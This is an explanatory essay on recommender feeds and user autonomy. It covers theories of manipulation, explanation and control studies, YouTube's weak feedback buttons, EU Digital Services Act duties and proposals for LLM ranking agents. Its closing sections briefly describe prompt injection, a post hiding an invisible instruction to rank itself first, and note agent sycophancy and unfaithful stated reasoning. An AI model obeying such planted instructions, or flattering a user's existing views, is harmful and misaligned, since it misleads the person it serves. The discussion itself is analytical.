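| Susser and colleagues | Probably not manipulation, since it exploits no weakness | Manipulation, which harms her even if the benefit justifies it |
| Rubel and colleagues | Permissible if she would endorse the resulting beliefs and isn't owed notice | Harder to defend, since the method works through anger |
| Greene and colleagues | The company still chose the goal without asking her | The same, and the method also bypasses her judgment |
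| Coeckelbergh | Her false beliefs become easier to revise | She has more true beliefs but less control over how she got them |
| Graff | Little risk to her autonomy | A risk that annoyance keeps pulling her away from her own plans |
| Benn and Lazar | Better information, but more unaccountable power for the company | The same |

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people even when it leads them towards their own goals, because the harm is to how they decide. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and finds one morning that it has gone. The person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious. Susser and colleagues accept that saving a life could justify manipulation. Knowing more about road safety is a smaller benefit, and the company could have offered it openly.

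Rubel and colleagues defend a real system of the milder kind, Facebook's Click-Gap, announced in April 2019. It compares how much of a website's traffic comes from Facebook with how much comes from the rest of the internet. A site that is popular only on Facebook is probably exploiting the feed, so Facebook moves its posts down. Rubel and colleagues call this paternalism, even though users can still post and follow whatever they like. They compare it to Molly buying her absent-minded friend Ray a smoke alarm without offering first, because she knows he would refuse. They think Click-Gap is permissible because most people want accurate beliefs and would, on reflection, endorse the beliefs they form without junk content.

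This is persuasive about Click-Gap, which Facebook announced, but the secret version fits less well with their own example of the husband. If the cyclist's knowledge depends on a setting that the company could reverse without telling her, she is relying on its goodwill, however benevolent it is now. Benn and Lazar see a dilemma here. They think the only way to repair platforms that rank for engagement is to give people information that is good for them, whether they want it or not, and that this would give the same companies even more power.

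An app that is open about its goal may still manipulate its users. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds its users of their goals and encourages them to question habits they picked up from other people. Cordula uses it enthusiastically, decides that several old friendships were merely conventional, and drops them to train for a triathlon. She endorses these choices on reflection, so she counts as autonomous on the theory that Susser and colleagues rely on. Klenk and Hancock nevertheless think that the app has manipulated her, and conclude that people can be manipulated without losing their autonomy. The example is less clear than they suggest, because an app that openly gives Cordula reasons for and against her friendships may simply have helped her make a decision she will regret.

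One way to judge the secret teacher is to ask what would happen if the company told everyone about it. If the cyclist would still learn just as much, the company had no good reason to keep quiet. If she would learn less because she resented having her annoyance used, the method depended on her not knowing. Benn and Lazar don't think manipulation has to be covert, but they agree that it is morally suspect to hide a fact because people would resist if they knew it. So a wrong remains even when the outcome is good. In the milder version, the wrong is small, and telling people would remove most of it.

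### Three questions about a system

The accounts disagree about definitions, but together they suggest three questions to ask about any system that selects what people see:

1. **Can the user understand the selection?** She should be able to find out roughly why an item is there and what kind of item is missing. This follows from the objection to hidden influence and from the idea that users are owed some information. Miller and Record's argument about justified belief supports it too.
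2. **Can the user evaluate it by her own aims?** She needs some way to compare what the system is trying to achieve with what she is trying to do. Greene and colleagues' concern for self-determination and Graff's concern for people's longer-term commitments both require this.
3. **Can the user change it?** If she concludes that the selection doesn't serve her, she should be able to alter it, or replace it at a reasonable cost. Otherwise she depends on the company's goodwill, and any control she has over her beliefs stops at noticing the problem.

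The questions are about what a user can do, not what she does every day. Susser and colleagues likewise say that autonomous people must be able to reflect on their motives, but needn't do so before every choice. The cyclist can enjoy her feed for months without thinking about its objective, as long as she could look into it if she began to have doubts.

A chronological feed does well on the first two questions, since the rule is obvious and she can see whether it suits her, but she can change it only by following different people. X's For You feed gets a mixed result. The company has published the feed's weights, but she can't find out why a given post came first for her, and her main way to object is to tap "not interested" without knowing whether it will work. The secret teacher fails all three questions, although she knows more because of it.

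The feed whose objective she wrote herself passes all three. She could still use it to fill her evenings with people who agree with her about cycle lanes, and become confident in a mistaken view. She would then have harmed her own beliefs, but the company would not have wronged her by leaving the choice to her.

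## Whether explanations and controls restore the user's agency

The cyclist can write her own objective for a feed only if somebody gives her a way to do it. Most proposals are more modest. They leave the company's ranking in place and add explanations and controls. Mateescu proposes that people who use adaptive systems should be able to observe how a system adapts to them, interpret the change and correct it. The 2025 paper suggests features that designers could build into a feed for each purpose:

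- To help a user observe the adaptation, the feed could display a notice such as "We're showing you more of X because you clicked on Y."
- To help her interpret it, a tool could simulate what she would see if she had made different choices.
- To let her correct it, a "forget" button could remove an unwanted interaction from her record.

A notice might tell the cyclist that she is getting more posts about menacing cyclists because she replied to several of them. She could then simulate her feed without those replies and, if she preferred it, make the system forget them. Mateescu wants users to ask about trends as well as single items. This is sensible because she would learn very little from one infuriating post, and more from seeing that such posts had grown from 5% of her feed to 30% in a month.

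The paper is conceptual and reports no user trial. The simulation would also be hard to build well. A platform can rank today's posts again as if she had never replied to any of them. But to show her what her feed would look like in a month, it would have to predict what she would click on until then, using the same model she wants to check.

### What an explanation tells the user

Some platforms attach a short message to posts or advertisements, often under the heading "Why am I seeing this?" Such a message can be true and still leave out most of what determined the ranking. For example, the post that called for a ban on cyclists scored about 0.22 with X's August weights and a low chance of a "not interested" tap. Predicted replies added 0.25 points, while predicted likes added only 0.015, less than 6% of the positive points. The message "because you like posts about cycling" would be accurate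 about her history, but "because you often argue with posts like this one" would explain much more of the score.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what moved a post up the list. A platform or an auditor could check this by removing the behaviour the explanation cites from the user's history and ranking the posts again. If the post stays at the top, the explanation was incomplete at best. The check needs care, because two habits may each be enough to keep a post at the top, and removing only one would then change nothing.

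Even a faithful explanation may not help people judge what they see. Mateescu notes that users may find explanations hard to interpret, or ignore them when they have little to do with what the user wants. An explanation can also make people more accepting without making them more discerning. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, and a user accepts 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The table compares two explanations:

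| | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Reassuring explanation | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Informative explanation | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Only the informative explanation makes users better at telling good recommendations from bad, but a company that measured only acceptance would choose the reassuring one and conclude that the informative one did nothing. An explanation can also make people doubt sound information, as the label did in Zhong and Deng's study of reviews. To test whether explanations improve judgment, researchers have to include some bad recommendations on purpose and see whether people reject more of those in particular.

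An ordinary user learns even less about a particular post from published source code. X's code can't show the cyclist why one post came first for her, but the large weight it gives replies is a reason for her to stop answering posts she dislikes. She will probably hear about that weight from a journalist or a developer, who may get it wrong, as many readers did with the weight on reports. Code helps users more when experts can use it to test a company's claims about its feed, but the experts also need the trained model and data on how it affects real people.

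### A news feed with sliders

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested a recommender that let people see and change what it had inferred about them. The paper dates from 2024 and was posted in July 2026. Its 102 American participants used the system between September and December 2021.

Participants first answered questions about their interest in and views on 11 political topics, such as abortion, guns and taxes. The recommender used the answers to choose from 35,000 news articles, each rated from −2 (extremely liberal) to 2 (extremely conservative). Participants saw one article at a time and continued until they had voted 30 of them up or down, which took about an hour. Half could influence the system only by voting. The other half also had two sliders for each topic. One showed the average political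 position of the articles at the top of their ranking, and the other how much of the ranking the topic took up. Moving a slider immediately changed the order of the articles.

The system calculated each article's score like this:

score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the user's profile

The profile held the user's interests and positions, taken first from the questionnaire and then from the sliders, so stated preferences counted for more than the model's prediction. X's formula has no term for stated preferences.

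The researchers measured extremeness as the top 200 articles' average distance from zero, so it could range from 0 to 2. They divided participants into thirds by how extreme their articles were at the start. Some of the voting group's figures are calculated from the published differences.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change with votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
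| Middle third | −0.43 | about −0.12 |
| Highest third | −0.40 | about −0.01 |

Among people with sliders, those whose articles started out fairly partisan moved towards the centre, while those whose articles started out mild moved slightly away from it. The researchers suggest that people may be looking for a "sweet spot". The evidence for this is only suggestive, because each third of the sample had just 34 people, split between the two groups, and none of the differences between the groups met the paper's stricter standard for testing several hypotheses at once.

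The sliders did not stop the feeds from becoming narrower. On a scale from 0 to 1, the political diversity of the top articles fell by 0.17 for people with sliders and by 0.16 for people without them. A feed can become milder and narrower at the same time. For example, a feed with articles spread evenly over the five ratings has an extremeness of 1.2 and a diversity of 1, and both fall to 0 if the user moves everything to the centre.

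The design of the sliders may have contributed to this. They showed and set only an average, and an average of 0 can mean that every article is neutral or that half come from each extreme. A user who wanted to read both sides on taxes could not ask for that.

According to the paper's abstract, the transparent system helped users realise they were in a filter bubble, but the direct evidence comes from the voting group, which had no sliders. After the session, both groups agreed that they had seen politically diverse articles. The slider group agreed even though they had been sent to the page with their averages after every five articles. The researchers then showed the voting group a chart of the political positions of the articles they had been shown, and their agreement dropped substantially. Seeing the spread of positions seems to have corrected a belief that seeing the averages did not,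 although asking the same question again straight after the chart may have hinted at the expected answer.

The people with sliders also said they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less. The researchers suspect this was because the interface took more effort or led people to articles they found uncomfortable. In the second case, lower enjoyment could be a sign that the control was working.

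Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preference can reduce what people see from the other side. Someone who knows this and still wants a narrow feed is exercising control over it. It is harder to say this of the people in the news study, whose feeds became narrower while they believed they were seeing a diverse selection. Showing the effect of each setting beside it would at least let people know what they were choosing.

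### More controls on a learning platform

Adding controls doesn't necessarily make people feel more in control. Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Different Levels of User Control*, studied CourseMapper, an online learning platform that recommends videos. The 184 participants each chose a course on Python, nutrition or English, marked the concepts they didn't understand and received videos about them. The researchers randomly assigned 46 people to each of four versions:

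- The basic version offered nothing beyond marking concepts.
- The input version let people revise the list of concepts and say how much each one mattered.
- The process version let people choose among four algorithms and adjust the factors in the ranking.
- The output version let people sort and save the videos and say whether they were helpful.

Participants then rated the system. All the ratings are on five-point scales except trust, which has seven points.

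| Average rating | Basic | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.96 |
| Transparency | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| Trust | 4.84 | 4.97 | 4.89 | 4.72 |
| Satisfaction | 3.61 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.56 |
| Quality of recommendations | 3.64 | 3.83 | 3.64 | 3.63 |

Only perceived control differed significantly across the versions, and less than 5% of its variation was due to the version used. People felt more in control with the input version than with the output version, but no other two versions clearly differed. None of the versions with added controls did significantly better than the basic version on any measure. With 46 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects.

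Of the basic version's 46 users, 35 described some sense of control, and 23 pointed out that the recommendations followed the concepts they had marked themselves. This version may have done well because people had already told it what they needed. If so, telling a system what you need may contribute more to a sense of control than a panel of algorithm settings.

Ul Ain and colleagues measured how people felt after a session of about half an hour, but not whether they learned more or noticed a poor recommendation. A button that did nothing might also make people feel in control in a session that short, so the ratings can't show whether the controls gave people any real power over what they saw.

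### Buttons that do little, and buttons nobody presses

In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested how well YouTube's controls prevent unwanted recommendations, meaning videos similar to one the user had rejected. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that recorded their YouTube recommendations. Compared with doing nothing, pressing "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" 12%, removing a video from the watch history 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers.

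That is a fair reason not to treat one tap as a ban on a subject. But a viewer who would have seen ten unwanted videos still sees about nine after pressing "Not interested". Hardly anyone could notice that difference, so the viewer could reasonably conclude that the button is broken. People like Meng and colleagues' participants, who had mostly given up on influencing their apps, may have been reacting to controls whose effects were too weak to notice.

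Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, say that usually only a small minority of users adopt the controls they are offered, and Mateescu describes existing controls as often hidden or underused. The two experiments avoided this problem by leading people to the controls. Participants in the CourseMapper study were told to use them, and the news recommender opened the slider page automatically, including whenever someone voted down three articles in a row. If only 5% of users on a real platform moved the sliders, and each of them got the largest reduction in extremeness found in the study, average extremeness across all users would fall by about 0.02.

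A control can be valuable even if few people use it. A satisfied user has no reason to change the setting, but being able to change it still leaves her less subject to the company's decisions. This is true only if she knows the control exists, can find it easily and can trust it to stay as she left it. A setting that returns to the company's choice every time she closes the app gives her very little control.

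### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 27 requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must state at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering items, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from where the items appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests.

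These duties would give the cyclist general information, as published code does, and put it in a document that few people read. She could also turn profiling off, but companies wouldn't have to let her keep a personalised feed and change what it is optimised for. The duties also don't require the feed without profiling to be good. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm off didn't measurably change people's opinions.

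A Dutch lawsuit shows how much users' control depends on details of the interface. In 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over the choice of timeline on its apps. According to the group's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026), it won, and an appeal court upheld the judgment and doubled the penalty for non-compliance. The court ordered Meta to let users switch easily where they see the timeline and to respect their choice, which the apps may not reset when someone checks their messages or closes the app.

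Checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders took months. The company introduced the changes in stages, and two months after many users had them, at least 4% still saw the old interface. Meta also often showed different versions to different groups to test them, so anything odd a tester saw could be an experiment, a fault or a failure to carry out the order. By August 2026, Bits of Freedom thought that Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, an assessment that is more credible because the group opposes Meta. The group still disputed whether Meta had acted in time, and Meta had taken the case to the highest court.

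Ireland's media regulator began inquiries into the recommender feeds on Facebook and Instagram in May 2026, and Meta asked a court to halt them in July, as reported in The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

The European Commission's November finding against TikTok's For You feed rests on other parts of the Act, namely Article 34, on assessing risks, and Article 35, on reducing them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). These duties require the company to make the feed safer for everyone, including people who never open a settings menu, so a platform could breach them even if its user controls worked perfectly.

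On 3 December the Commission made another preliminary finding under the risk duties, about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that even users who recognised such advertisements lacked adequate tools to report them.

It is harder to say how many people use the option without profiling. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, 24% of active X users already used the chronological feed in 2023. This suggests that a sizeable minority will use such a feed where it is easy to reach. However, X's users may differ from TikTok's or Instagram's, and the sample included no Europeans.

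*Beyond possessive agency* argues that these EU and UK rules wrongly treat agency as something an individual has, when on TikTok and YouTube it emerges from what users and algorithms do together. A year of using her personalised feed may have influenced the cyclist's decision to keep it. This is a good reason not to rely on choice alone, but being able to switch off personalisation still helps people who have come to dislike their feed, even if the feed contributed to that dislike.

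### Telling the system what you want

A system can ask users what they like instead of guessing from their behaviour. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model reads what a user has said about the articles they like, then estimates the probability that the user would be interested in a new article. This requires no click data from that user or anyone else.

Lazar and colleagues argue that a small company, or the user's own device, could do the ranking with a language model, which can read a post and a description of what somebody wants and judge whether they match. Today's recommenders mostly learn what an item is from how large numbers of people react to it, so they need to record behaviour on a huge scale. Companies with more users can therefore make better predictions, which attract more users. "Middleware", meaning rival ranking services that sit between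 a platform and its users, has largely stalled because the platforms keep the behavioural data to themselves.

Their proposed recommender has four parts:

1. A description of the user's preferences, which the user can read and correct.
2. A record of what the feed has shown so far, including how varied it was.
3. A way of finding candidates, either on one platform or by browsing the web.
4. A model that uses the other three to rank the candidates.

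The cyclist might write that she wants accident figures, arguments from both sides about the new lane and no more than one angry post a day. She could not have asked for both sides with the sliders in the news study, which had no setting for it. If the feed still made her angry, she could ask why it had chosen a post and edit the description. The same agent could follow her friends across Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon, so she could leave one platform without losing touch with them.

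There is some evidence that written preferences work. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which recommenders using preference profiles in ordinary language performed about as well as matrix factorisation. They accept that their proposal needs testing as a complete system, and they have no easy answer to the objection that most people prefer a feed that requires no input. If an agent needs a conversation before it shows anything, people could neglect it as much as they do the settings menu.

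An agent may also revert to inferring preferences from behaviour. *iAgent* (2025), which proposes an agent as a shield between users and recommenders, notes that recommendation agents commonly use a record of past interactions as their memory. If the cyclist's agent stores every argument she joined, it may infer that she enjoys them, whatever she wrote. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), which calls such agents "Attention Guardians", expects the major platforms to restrict them, so they may work best on open networks such as Mastodon.

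### Depending on the agent instead

If one agent chooses everything the cyclist reads, she depends on it more than she did on any single feed. Lazar and colleagues warn that agents could become universal intermediaries and give technology companies finer control over people's lives. A trusted agent with a detailed description of her hopes and worries would also be well placed to manipulate her. Outsiders might manipulate her through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as a post with an invisible instruction to rank it first. Lazar and colleagues consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation.

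They think fears of an extreme filter bubble are probably exaggerated, because most people don't choose to live in one and users can tell an agent to look for variety. But participants in the news study didn't notice their feeds narrowing, which is some reason for doubt. Sycophancy is another, because an assistant may favour confirming examples without being told to, as the default assistant in Batista and Griffiths's experiment seemed to. If the cyclist mentions that she believes in the lane, her agent may find articles that agree with her, and she may trust them more because she wrote the instructions.

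An agent's explanations also need checking. It can answer "Why did you show me this?" fluently, but Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning isn't perfectly faithful to how it reached its answer. The cyclist could test an explanation by changing the preference it mentions and seeing whether the ranking changes.

A written description of her preferences gives her one protection that a feed's hidden profile doesn't, because she can copy it to a rival agent and compare the results. If two agents with the same instructions choose very different articles about the lane, at least one of them is adding something she didn't ask for. If they agree, they may still share a bias, especially if both run on the same model.

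She could also check a random sample of the posts her agent rejected. If she read 20 and wanted none of them, she could be 95% confident that she would want fewer than about 14% of all the rejected posts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A separate program would have to draw the sample, because a sample picked by the agent would be another filtered selection.
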